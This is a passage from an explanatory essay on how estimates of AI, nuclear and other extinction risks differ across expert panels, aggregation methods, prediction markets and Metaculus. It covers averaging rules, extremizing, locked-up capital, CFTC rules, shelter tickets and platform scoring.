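The difference in definitions makes the disagreement larger. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans, while the nine were asked about the death of most humans, so the tournament's question should get the higher probability. The tournament's superforecasters gave only a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI. If they had been asked the nine's question with a 2100 deadline, their answer would presumably have fallen between 0.38% and 2%.

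The same group's estimates can move a lot when only the wording of the question changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow in the years to 2030, and at 5% if it is rapid. Extending the deadline to 2100 doubled both figures, to 2% and 10%. The assumption about progress mattered more than the extra fifty years, and a headline that omits it can be off by a factor of five.

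Differences in membership are easier to see when everyone answers the same question. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites, asked 11 of its members for the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before such systems existed. The combined answer was 25%, and individual answers ran from 3% to 91.5%. The organiser reported a separate figure of 14% for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. Many members of that movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, consider AI one of the gravest risks.

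The five put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2100 at 86%, compared with 81% for the whole group, but they were less worried about the consequences. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070, they gave a 23% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while the whole group gave 38%. These samples are tiny. The organiser dropped the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest, so the 14% is based on only three people's answers.

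Samotsvety recruited mostly by track record but added some strong forecasters through social connections. The organiser acknowledges that this tilted the group towards effective altruism. Most members had also read a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Either the recruitment or the reading could explain why the group is so much more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. The organiser gives the group's forecasts more weight than those of superforecasters in general, but admits to being biased on that point.

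The widest gap came from a project that deliberately brought together people who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the two groups as 11 specialists concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Asked the same question, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When the question covered a broader set of harms over the next 1,000 years, the answers were 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon harm could occur and which harms would count, and less about whether AI is dangerous at all.

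Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the 0.12% and 20% don't show how much two ordinary panels would differ. But the figures do support the forecaster who claimed to be able to guarantee a high or low answer by choosing the five superforecasters. If a panel of five were drawn from these two groups and each member gave their own group's figure, the median would be 0.12% with three sceptics and two concerned members. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned member would raise it to 20%.

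The same forecaster thought that many members of even a fairly chosen panel would be convinced if they spent two weeks talking to the researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, though perhaps because groups drift towards agreement rather than because of the evidence. So a panel's answer also depends on whom its members talk to beforehand, which an organiser controls too.

### Mean, median or odds

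A panel's estimate depends on how its members' forecasts are combined. If the five members of a hypothetical panel put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is 7.3%.

Samotsvety used a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 30% becomes 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. For n people the combined odds are

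combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

For the invented panel, the geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of 0.0010 × 0.0050 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.4286, which is 0.0163, or a probability of 1.6%. Leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts first, as the group did, gives 1.4%.

The mean makes sense if one of the five members has the right view and nobody can tell which. Each view then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the probability of the event is the mean of the five forecasts. But the mean depends mostly on the most worried member, whose 30% contributes 6 of the 7.3 percentage points. If that member had said 60%, the mean would have been 13.3%.

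The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members are making noisy estimates of the same number and tend to be off by a multiple rather than by a fixed number of percentage points. It is much less sensitive to the high forecast than the mean is. Changing 30% to 60% raises the result only from 1.6% to 2.0%. But it gives extremely small forecasts a lot of influence. If the member who said 0.1% had said 0.001%, the result would have dropped to 0.6%, while the mean would have barely changed. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the panel's result zero, which is one reason to drop the extremes.

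The median is resistant to both kinds of outlier, but it can jump when a panel splits into camps. In the example with sceptics and concerned members, replacing one person raised the median from 0.12% to 20%. The same swap raised the mean from 8% to 12% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.0% to 2.9%.

Past accuracy doesn't settle which averaging rule to use for extinction forecasts. On the tournament's questions, Atanasov and colleagues compared averaging the probabilities with taking the geometric mean of the odds. The superforecaster poll scored 0.156 under one rule and 0.157 under the other. The rules give similar answers when forecasts are near the middle of the scale and fairly close together, but different answers when some people say one in a thousand and others say one in three, as they do about AI.

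An organiser can also give some members more weight than others. Choosing the weights requires knowing each member's bias and variability and how correlated the members' errors are, all of which are hard to estimate from a short record. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* offers a statistical test of whether there are enough past judgments to trust a weighted average over a simple one. For a panel of five with a short shared record, equal weights are safer.

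### Extremizing a small number

Extremizing can shrink a small probability several times over, and the smaller the probability, the larger the factor by which it shrinks. With the exponent of 1.32 that Atanasov and colleagues used for teams of superforecasters, the formula turns 30% into 25% and 10% into 5.2%, but it turns 1% into 0.23% and 0.1% into 0.011%.

The invented panel could therefore report any of these figures:

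| How the five forecasts are combined | Before extremizing | After extremizing (1.32) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0.43% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without the highest and lowest | 1.4% | 0.35% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.23% |

The largest figure is more than 30 times the smallest, although the five people said the same thing throughout.

Even on geopolitical questions, the best exponent was not very stable. When the researchers applied the adjustment to the superforecaster market, they used 1.32, the best exponent for the previous season's ordinary market, but 1.75 would have been best for the season they were scoring. The choice hardly affected accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.161 for 1.32 and 0.158 for 1.75. But it makes a sevenfold difference to a forecast of 1%, which becomes about 0.2% with an exponent of 1.32 and 0.03% with 1.75.

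Extremizing also assumes that the members hold different evidence, but forecasters who have all read the same few reports on extinction have much less private knowledge to pool. If they say 1% because they share the same evidence and doubts, lowering the estimate to 0.23% makes it more confident than any of their own forecasts, with no extra evidence to support the change.

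## Why market prices say little about extinction

A prediction market doesn't need anyone to choose its participants or decide how to average their opinions. When a price is wrong, anyone who knows better can profit by trading until it is right. This works well for elections and interest-rate decisions, where traders collect their winnings within months, but people who know that a price on human extinction is wrong usually can't make money by correcting it.

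### Seventy-three years without interest

Consider a disaster that most people would survive. A "yes" share pays $1 in 2100 if some catastrophe has killed more than 10% of humanity by then, and a "no" share pays $1 if none has. Suppose the true probability is 1%, traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest on the money it holds. A dollar that arrives in 73 years is then worth

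$1 / 1.04^73 = 5.7 cents

today. A "no" share is almost certain to pay, so it is worth about 5.7 cents. A "yes" share is worth 1% of that, or about 0.06 cents. But the two shares together cost $1, because the exchange has to hold enough to pay the winner.

A trader who knows the true probability would therefore buy "yes" only below 0.06 cents and "no" only below 5.7 cents, when "yes" costs more than about 94 cents. If the price of "yes" is anywhere in between, they do best by not trading, so the correct price of 1 cent is no more stable than a price of 50 cents.

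The range hardly changes if the exchange pays "yes" holders as soon as the catastrophe happens. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, a "yes" share would be worth about 0.3 cents. Traders could also sell before 2100, but they would profit only if other people moved the price, and those people would be weighing the same payoffs. The chance to resell can even keep a price implausibly high. Someone who buys "yes" on whether Jesus will return this year may only be hoping that "no" holders will want their cash back before December and sell cheaply, which would push up the price of "yes".

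*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* examines the same problem on a real site, Long Bets, which launched in 2002 and takes even-odds bets on distant events, with the winnings going to charity. If the site's fund earns 3% a year and the stock market earns 7%, then on any bet longer than about 18 years, even a person certain of winning would raise more for charity by investing the money in stocks. If the fund earns nothing, the limit falls to between 10 and 11 years. By early 2017 the site had registered only 29 bets. The unfinished ones had about $1.04 million at stake, including $1 million in a single bet between Warren Buffett and a hedge-fund manager. Buffett invested the stakes for that bet outside the site's fund.

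Paying interest on stakes removes most of the difficulty. If the exchange also pays 4%, the winner of each contract collects about $17.50 in 2100, and the shares are worth 99 cents and 1 cent today. Private bettors can arrange something similar. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox describes a bet with Robin Hanson about which kind of advanced AI will come first. The loser owes whatever $3,000 in a stock-market fund has grown to by then.

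The reward for correcting a small error is still tiny. If "yes" trades at 2 cents, twice its true value, a trader who buys "no" at 98 cents can expect to earn 4.014% a year instead of 4%. A modest fee would eliminate that extra return. The interest the exchange pays also has to match what traders can get elsewhere. If it paid 3.5%, the "no" share would be worth about 70 cents, and "yes" could trade anywhere from 0.7 to 30 cents without attracting an informed trader.

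### What the winnings would buy

Even with full interest, the price depends on what money is worth after the disaster. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, and let m be the value to a trader of a dollar afterwards, compared with a dollar in a world where nothing happened. The price at which that trader is indifferent between the two sides is

price of "yes" = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If a dollar is worth as much after the catastrophe as it is without one, m is 1 and a 1% risk trades at 1 cent. If the banks have failed and there is little to buy, m might be 0.1, and the price falls to 0.1 cents. If money still works, survivors who have lost their homes may need a dollar more than they do today. If m is then 5, the same 1% risk trades at 4.8 cents. Someone who sees only the price can't tell how much of it reflects the probability, p, and how much reflects m.

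For extinction, m is zero, so a "yes" share is worth nothing whether the probability is 0.1% or 50%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that this pushes traders towards "no", the only side that can pay out. A slow extinction might leave "yes" holders some time to spend their winnings, though probably not in a functioning economy. A trader could also buy "yes" in the hope of selling it during a scare, but the last buyer would be left with a worthless share. If everyone can see that, nobody should want to be the last buyer, or to buy earlier in the hope of selling to one.

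Risk aversion also distorts the price. If the market pays interest on stakes, a trader who believes the risk is 1% and buys "yes" at half a cent will double their money on average, but has a 99% chance of losing it all. A hundred independent bets like this would give them a 63% chance of winning at least once. There is only one contract on a catastrophe by 2100, so a cautious trader will stake very little on it.

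Caution can also push the price up. Even if everyone agrees that a disaster has a 3% chance, a small investor may pay 3.5 cents for protection that pays $1 if it happens, and a much richer investor may be willing to sell it at that price. For the same reason, a home insurance premium is not a direct measure of the chance of a house fire.

With so little to gain, few people trade. Even with Hanson's automated market maker, a small correction isn't lucrative. With the settings from the 2011–2015 tournament, moving a price from 0.5% to a true probability of 1% would cost $126 if nothing happened and earn about $17,300 if the event occurred. The expected profit is $49, compared with about $490 for moving the earlier nuclear-test contract from $50 to a correct price of $59.87. An organiser could raise both rewards by subsidising the market more heavily, but a trader would still have to research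 extinction extensively for a small expected gain.

### Who learns from losing

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, thinks the larger problem is that people can learn little about rare disasters from a market. Traders who greatly overestimate the risk keep buying "yes" and gradually lose their money. Traders who underestimate it keep making money, so nothing corrects them until the disaster happens. Even then, they lose money only if someone survives to enforce the contracts. Because people also tend to follow the crowd and learn best from quick feedback, Armstrong expects market prices for these risks to be too low.

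Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and "yes" trades at 0.2 cents on a series of one-year contracts. A trader who knows the true risk should buy every year. But there is an 82% chance that no disaster happens in 20 years, in which case the trader loses every bet and looks just like an alarmist. The trader's losses go to people who underestimated the risk, which gives them more influence over the next price. On everyday questions, such a losing streak would end soon enough for the better forecaster to recover.

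Armstrong's argument implies that prices will be too low, but locked-up capital mostly allows prices that are too high, because a price can be much further above 1 cent than below it. The two errors don't reliably cancel, and their relative size depends on the length of the contract and who trades it.

### Disputes and sabotage

Someone also has to determine the outcome of a market. After a catastrophe, it might take years to establish whether 10% of humanity had died or 8%, and the exchange might no longer exist. The definition of extinction can also cause problems. In a discussion of a Manifold market on extinction before 2030, one user noted that the rules mention only biological humans. If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, the market would resolve to "yes" and the winners could still collect.

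Markets on wars are also hard to settle. In a rule proposed in June, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives exchanges, warned that the "fog of war" can hide whether an event took place (Federal Register, 2026). It also doubted that prices would match the true odds, because the people who know most about a planned attack are often forbidden to trade. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, argues that insiders' trades hurt other traders but should make prices more accurate. Both points could hold for a nuclear strike, in which case the price would reflect what insiders know only if one of them traded illegally.

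The CFTC's other worry was that people might commit violence to win a bet. It also described how attackers could buy "no" on their own target to make an attack look unlikely and draw the authorities' attention elsewhere.

Readers of Fox's post disagreed about how serious the risk of sabotage is. One was willing to bet that, soon after someone created a large incentive for catastrophe, "wicked people will do something horrible to win". Another replied that anyone can already bet against an oil company's shares and then blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists don't seem to fund themselves that way. The first pointed out that gamblers have long bribed referees and injured players, but conceded that markets limited to events too big for a small group to influence would cause little trouble. Extinction is probably such an event, and a saboteur wouldn't survive to collect the winnings. The danger is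 greater for contracts on smaller disasters, such as a disease outbreak, which someone could cause and survive.

### What traders could bet on in 2026

Polymarket offered contracts on nuclear detonations for several years. It took down the latest one in March 2026 during a conflict involving Iran. According to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026), critics feared that people with secret military information could profit. The reported amount traded was at least $650,000 in The Block, more than $838,000 in HODL FM's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation market*, and close to $1 million in 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. The prices of the earlier contracts in the table come from AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash*.

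Manifold, a play-money site, has many markets on extinction, and anyone can add another. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists a large one on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. Others have very few traders, such as Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, which had nine in May. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* gives a long list of these questions and warns that many had little trading.

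| Contract | Price of "yes" | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, nuclear detonation, 2023 | up to 19% | nearly $700,000 |
| Polymarket, nuclear detonation, 2025 | near 12% | over $1.7 million |
| Polymarket, nuclear detonation, 2026 | 22% shortly before removal | $650,000 to nearly $1 million |
| Manifold, AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 4.2 million in play money, 814 traders |
| Manifold, organisation responsible if AI does so | several answers | 496 in play money, 9 traders |

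The nuclear contracts that reached their deadlines all resolved to "no", but that is weak evidence that their prices were too high. Even if the true probabilities had been 19% and 12%, there would have been a 71% chance of no detonation in either year.

The interest traders lose by locking up their money can't fully explain those prices either. If a one-year contract pays no interest and the true probability is 1%, informed traders would bet against "yes" once its price rose above about 5 cents. The buyers of "yes" may have been frightened, wanted insurance, or thought that a nuclear test would count.

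Low returns on capital tied up until 2100 are a much better explanation for Manifold's 14% price. That price is 37 times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction caused by AI in the 2022 tournament. But a trader who was certain that humanity would survive would earn only 0.2% a year until 2100 by buying "no" at 86. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* makes the same complaint about low returns and says that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". Manifold's 814 traders can therefore leave the price at 14% even if most of them think it is absurd.

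After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, also faced a political backlash over a contract on whether the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be "out". It later offered refunds, according to BingX's *Polymarket withdraws $650K nuclear detonation market* (2026).

### The American rules on war and death

A 2010 US law lets the CFTC block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency's 2011 rule, as written, banned all such contracts. *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that in practice the agency still judged them individually. The agency's June proposal dropped the blanket ban but described contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as "highly likely" to be against the public interest.

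The CFTC approved the final version of its public interest rule on December 4, 2026. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule will limit contracts on terrorism, assassination and war. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* says it takes effect 60 days after publication, though Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to strike it down.

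The June text defined war broadly enough to include a single missile strike. The CFTC would treat even a contract that never mentioned war as a war contract if an act of war could trigger a payout, unless the contract's terms excluded that possibility. On that reading, contracts on extinction or on the death of 10% of humanity would be war contracts.

An exchange could avoid this by listing only contracts on asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics. But it would then have no price for the risk from nuclear war or engineered diseases, and readers would need another source for those risks to estimate the total. The proposal's reasons against blocking a contract also included the risk that a ban could push trading to less regulated foreign markets.

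### Betting on near misses

Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, such as asteroids that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, or laboratory accidents. These events happen repeatedly and traders survive to collect their winnings, so betting could correct excessive optimism as well as excessive pessimism.

A forecast of near misses is hard to turn into a probability of disaster. A rule of thumb from other fields is one accident for every 100 to 400 near misses. If market prices implied 20 nuclear near misses by 2100, the rule would give roughly a 5% to 20% chance of a nuclear accident or war, but nobody knows whether it holds for nuclear weapons. People also disagree about what to count. The Cuban missile crisis clearly qualifies, but the Berlin airlift is less clear because it began before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. A near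 miss with an engineered virus might stay secret. US exchanges will also struggle to offer markets on some events, including wars between nuclear powers, which are perhaps the most informative.

Smaller disasters could serve the same purpose. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−α) for some exponent α. Suppose a market gives a 20% chance to a disaster that kills at least a million people. Extinction would mean 8 billion deaths, or 8,000 times as many. The implied chance of extinction is 0.55% if α is 0.4, but 0.09% if α is 0.6. Even if the 20% is exactly right and the power law holds all the way to extinction, the two exponents give estimates that differ sixfold.

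### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson's own solution, in *Refuge Markets*, is to trade tickets to a shelter, which would stay valuable until close to the end of the world. An organiser would build the shelter, perhaps in a mine, stock it with years of food and staff it with experts. The remaining places would go to amateurs with tickets for particular dates. If traders thought a disaster was becoming more likely, they would pay more for a ticket.

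The price of a shelter ticket would also move with interest rates and general wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson proposes to correct for this by comparing it with the price of a ticket to a nearby resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets people will exchange for one shelter ticket then measures the danger. Some tickets could be valid only if a certain policy went ahead, such as a project to cool the climate. Their prices would show whether traders thought the policy made disaster more likely.

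A small risk barely changes the price of a shelter ticket relative to a resort ticket. Suppose a week at the shelter or the resort is worth $500 to someone who values their life at $10 million, and that a shelter ticket gives them a 50% chance of surviving a disaster that would otherwise kill them. A 1% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about one in 380,000 each week. The shelter's protection is then worth about $13 a week, so one shelter ticket should trade for about 1.03 resort tickets. If the risk doubled but the shelter became half as likely to save them, the price would stay the same.

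That second number is very uncertain. Ticket holders might not arrive in time, and a commenter on Hanson's proposal predicted that the powerful would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replies that prices are still useful if there is a substantial chance that the shelter will honour its tickets. The doubt does little harm to a comparison of two policies unless one of them makes the shelter less likely to honour its tickets. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it doesn't provide the probability of a disaster.

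Ticket prices also can't reflect the risk of a disaster that kills everyone in the shelter, as any extinction event would. The tickets might be useful for judging policies on nuclear winter or a pandemic. Hanson thinks they would probably avoid anti-gambling laws because they are rights to a physical service. Selling them wouldn't fund the shelter, so a sponsor would have to pay for it.

### Paying the pessimist first

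In a simpler bet, the sceptic pays the pessimist up front, and the pessimist repays the money with interest if the world survives. This way, nobody has to collect after extinction.

Suppose the sceptic pays the pessimist $100 today for repayment in ten years, when safe investments return 4% a year. With no risk of extinction, $148 would be a fair repayment. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% over the decade needs at least $150, and a pessimist who puts it at 20% will agree to repay up to $185. They can settle on any figure in between, and the one they choose is some evidence of what both believe.

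But the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay. If the pessimist puts the money in a locked account as security, they can't spend it before the world ends, so they have little reason to bet. If they spend it, they may have nothing left in ten years. If the sceptic demands extra interest to cover that risk, the larger repayment looks like a higher estimate of extinction. Two friends with steady incomes could manage such a bet, but it would be difficult to run a public market this way with thousands of strangers.

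### Reading interest rates

Every long-term loan is a small bet of this kind. People who expect the world to end have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. The bond market is enormous and needs no new contracts, so in principle it could reveal what investors believe.

Extinction risks of the size that forecasters usually give would have a very small effect on interest rates. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add about 0.014 percentage points to the annual interest rate on a loan. A 6% chance would add about 0.09. The gap between superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament therefore amounts to roughly 0.07 percentage points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or expected growth could easily hide. A belief that extinction was likely within ten years would have a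 much larger effect if the people who held it controlled enough money.

Even a large rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret. Fox notes that people who expect extinction have no reason to save for retirement, but neither do people who expect a utopia where savings are meaningless, and many people who don't save simply fail to plan ahead. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed an "Apocalypse Bet" along these lines. Hanson objected that the many influences on interest rates would be hard to separate, and Yudkowsky has since rejected the idea.

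### Asking the survivors

Traders could also bet on what people will later believe. One example is Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, whose creator promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability people should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The price stood at 38%, based on 17 traders and 388 units of play money.

This contract can pay either side if the world survives, which an ordinary extinction contract can't. But everyone who answers the poll will be a survivor, and they may disagree about whether civilisation was safe or lucky. Traders must also wait until 2100, and one user has already asked what will happen if the contract's creator has died by then.

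## How open platforms produce their estimates

Metaculus users post probabilities and earn points and a reputation. They don't have to lock up money until 2100, so the low returns that can leave a Manifold price stuck at 14% don't apply. Lehmann (2025), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, counts thousands of active users and over two million forecasts since 2015.

Metaculus users are not a cross-section of the public. Metaculus says that altruistic causes often inspire its community, and the site's main subjects include effective altruism and AI. One of its two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other powerful technologies. Forecasters on ordinary questions are self-selected, though moderators choose the questions.

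### How the points work

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two scores, both built on the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a coin toss. On a yes-or-no question,

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always earns zero. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't.

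The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters)

If three people forecast an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, and it happens, their Peer scores are +84, +41 and −124. Apart from rounding, Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time a question is open. A forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. The time before someone's first forecast counts as zero, as does any time left when a question resolves early. Without the rule for early resolution, people could exploit a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. It can resolve early only as "yes", so they could start near 100% and lower their forecasts as the deadline approached.

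Some tournaments on the site also pay cash. Each person's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, so doubling the total quadruples the share. This rewards people who forecast early and on every question.

### From many forecasts to one figure

The published Community Prediction is a median, so extreme answers have little effect on it, and it gives more weight to recent forecasts. If three equally weighted forecasts are 80%, 60% and 20%, the Community Prediction is 60%, and it stays there if the lowest forecast drops to 1%. If the 60% forecaster withdraws instead, it falls to 50%. The Community Prediction excludes bots by default, although *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they now come close to its accuracy.

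Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence the rest. Many tournaments hide it for longer, because people could score decently by copying it. On jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), the site apparently revealed it after one day. Most of the roughly 1,800 people who have answered could therefore see the crowd's forecast first, so their answers are less independent than 1,800 separate estimates would be.

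Until November 2024 the site also maintained the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by their past accuracy. Its record is now available only in a tool for comparing ways of combining forecasts. For questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Readers who look up extinction forecasts today see only the Community Prediction.

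### Points that arrive in 2100

Suppose a user thinks extinction before 2100 has a 1% chance. If humanity survives, entering 1% earns a Baseline score of 98.6, while entering 0.1%, the lowest probability the site now accepts, earns 99.9. If humanity dies out just before the deadline, the scores are −564 and −897. Given the user's belief, the honest answer scores about two points higher on average. But nobody would be left to receive the bad score, so a user who cares only about points would do better to enter 0.1%.

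The temptation is very weak. In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one commenter guessed that Metaculus has a 6% chance of existing in 2100, that a user has a 1% chance of being alive then, and that a surviving user has perhaps a 15% chance of still caring. Multiplied together, these give about a 1 in 10,000 chance of enjoying the extra 1.3 points. Another commenter argued that even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh that, though the temptation may be stronger on questions with nearer deadlines.

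The same arithmetic means that points give people almost no incentive to research the question properly. Metaculus's set of questions on global catastrophes, the Ragnarök series, offers little other incentive, because the site lists it as a question series, a format without prizes or medals.

For another long-range project, Metaculus offered $20,000 for forecasts of thirty measures of the state of the world, such as carbon emissions and nuclear stockpiles. It paid for accuracy only on outcomes one and three years ahead, and for good written analysis on outcomes 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. The analysis prizes give people a reason to think about the distant future, but the judges can assess only the argument, not whether the forecast is right.

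Metaculus doesn't let forecasters enter a probability below 0.1%. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. Someone who agreed would have to enter a probability at least a thousand times higher on Metaculus.

### The Ragnarök questions

The series mostly avoids this limit by splitting each risk into steps. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) asks about a fall of that size within any five years. Other questions assume that such a catastrophe happens and ask whether a particular cause was responsible. A third set asks whether a catastrophe from that cause would reduce the population by at least 95%. For AI, the community's answers give

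35% × 25% × 30% = 2.6%

as the chance of near-extinction by 2100. The second and third numbers come from a mid-2026 listing by Metaculus, and the first from October 2025. For nuclear war, Metaculus had 22% for the second step and Metaculus had 5% for the third. For biotechnology, Metaculus had 22.8% and 8%.

The table compares the results with the median superforecaster's answers from the 2022 tournament. An asterisk marks a figure obtained by multiplying the steps. Both sources use 2100 as the deadline.

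| Risk | Metaculus community | Superforecasters, October 2022 | Differences in definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 35% (October 2025) | 9.05% | Metaculus: population falls at least 10% in five years. Tournament: more than 10% of people die in five years |
| Catastrophe from AI | 8.8%* (2025–26) | 2.13% | As above |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 7.7%* (2025) | 4% | As above |
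| Catastrophe from engineered organisms | 8.0%* (2025) | 0.8% (survey after the tournament) | As above, and Metaculus includes other biotechnology |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% (October 2025) | 1% | Metaculus: humans go extinct. Tournament: fewer than 5,000 people left |
| Near-extinction from AI | 2.6%* (2025–26) | 0.38% | Metaculus: population falls at least 95% within 25 years. Tournament: fewer than 5,000 people left |
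| Near-extinction from nuclear war | 0.39%* (2025) | 0.074% | As above |

In the table, Metaculus's forecasts are far higher than the panel's for everything except total extinction, partly because they were made at different times. In June 2022, four months before the tournament ended, the skill-weighted Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe was 3.06%, not far from the superforecasters' 2.13%. By September 2023 it had roughly doubled, to 6.16%. For nuclear war, the weighted forecast in June 2022 was 1.87%, less than half the superforecasters' 4%. So the weighted forecasts from June 2022 were higher than the panel's for AI and lower for nuclear war, and the differences were much smaller than those in the table.

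The community's answers aren't fully consistent, because the percentages for the different causes add up to 111%. That total includes 20.6% for "other risks", 10% for climate change or geoengineering and 9% for natural pandemics, from Tamay's question on other risks (2021) and the questions listed beside it, as well as 2% for nanotechnology. Different people answered each question, with 468 answering the one about AI as the cause but only 33 the one about other risks.

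Even so, the figures are more consistent than the pair that started the debate. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps for each cause that has a severity question, then adding the results, gives about a 5.7% chance of near-extinction. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters give a 22% chance of extinction if the population falls below 400 million, about 95% below today's level. Multiplying the two gives 1.3%, close to the 1% on the main extinction question.

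### Why the weighted figure was lower

The plain and weighted forecasts once differed widely. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that the plain community forecasts on the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of a population fall of more than 95% by 2100, while the weighted forecasts implied 3.66%. AI accounted for 3.39 of those 3.66 percentage points in September 2023.

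The accurate forecasters' estimates may be closer to the truth. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this, since participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on that measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored well on it mainly because they predicted one another's views, which may only show that they belong to a small social group. The weighted forecast's record on ordinary questions is also a poor reason to prefer its figure, because its Brier score was only 0.001 better and the other figure is more than three times as high.

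Good short-term forecasters may also underestimate rare disasters. Many short-term questions are about dramatic changes that don't happen before the deadline. In Lehmann's set of 13 questions about sharp currency falls, for instance, 12 resolved to "no". People who do well on such questions may learn to expect things to stay the same.

Scoring can take a long time to correct that habit, just as traders who underestimate disasters take a long time to lose money. The site estimated each person's skill from many hundreds of forecasts, so a few lucky ones wouldn't have changed anyone's weight much. But this also meant that a user could have a high weight without being good at estimating small probabilities.

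Much of the gap may also have come from extremizing, whose effect compounds when probabilities from a chain of questions are multiplied together. An exponent of 1.5 would change the current AI forecasts of 35%, 25% and 30% to 28%, 16% and 22%, lowering the chance of near-extinction from 2.6% to 1.0%. Metaculus hasn't published its exact method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old gap reflected what its best forecasters believed.

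### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, by a Metaculus employee, compares the two sites over the same period on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from one to the other. Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap if the questions were independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine. The person who ran the bot chose the questions by personal preference, all from Metaculus, where they usually had many more forecasters than on Manifold. Another commenter suspected that some of the Manifold markets had fewer than ten trades. The result is good evidence against relying on thinly traded play-money markets, but weaker evidence against markets in general.

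A larger comparison, described in wasabipesto's *Calibration City*, includes real-money exchanges. It links 931 markets on Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus that predicted the same outcomes, which is at most 465 separate questions if every outcome appeared on at least two sites. By mid-2025 Kalshi was ahead, but only by a few percent. Metaculus was best on science, while Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport. The method was meant to give more credit to sites that were right earlier, which isn't the same as comparing them on the same days.

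Good Judgment's superforecasters weren't in either comparison. Their closest test against one of these sites is Karvetski's central-bank study, which matched forecasts by question and day and found that they outperformed Polymarket. Combining these results to rank superforecasters above Metaculus would be wrong because the questions were different.

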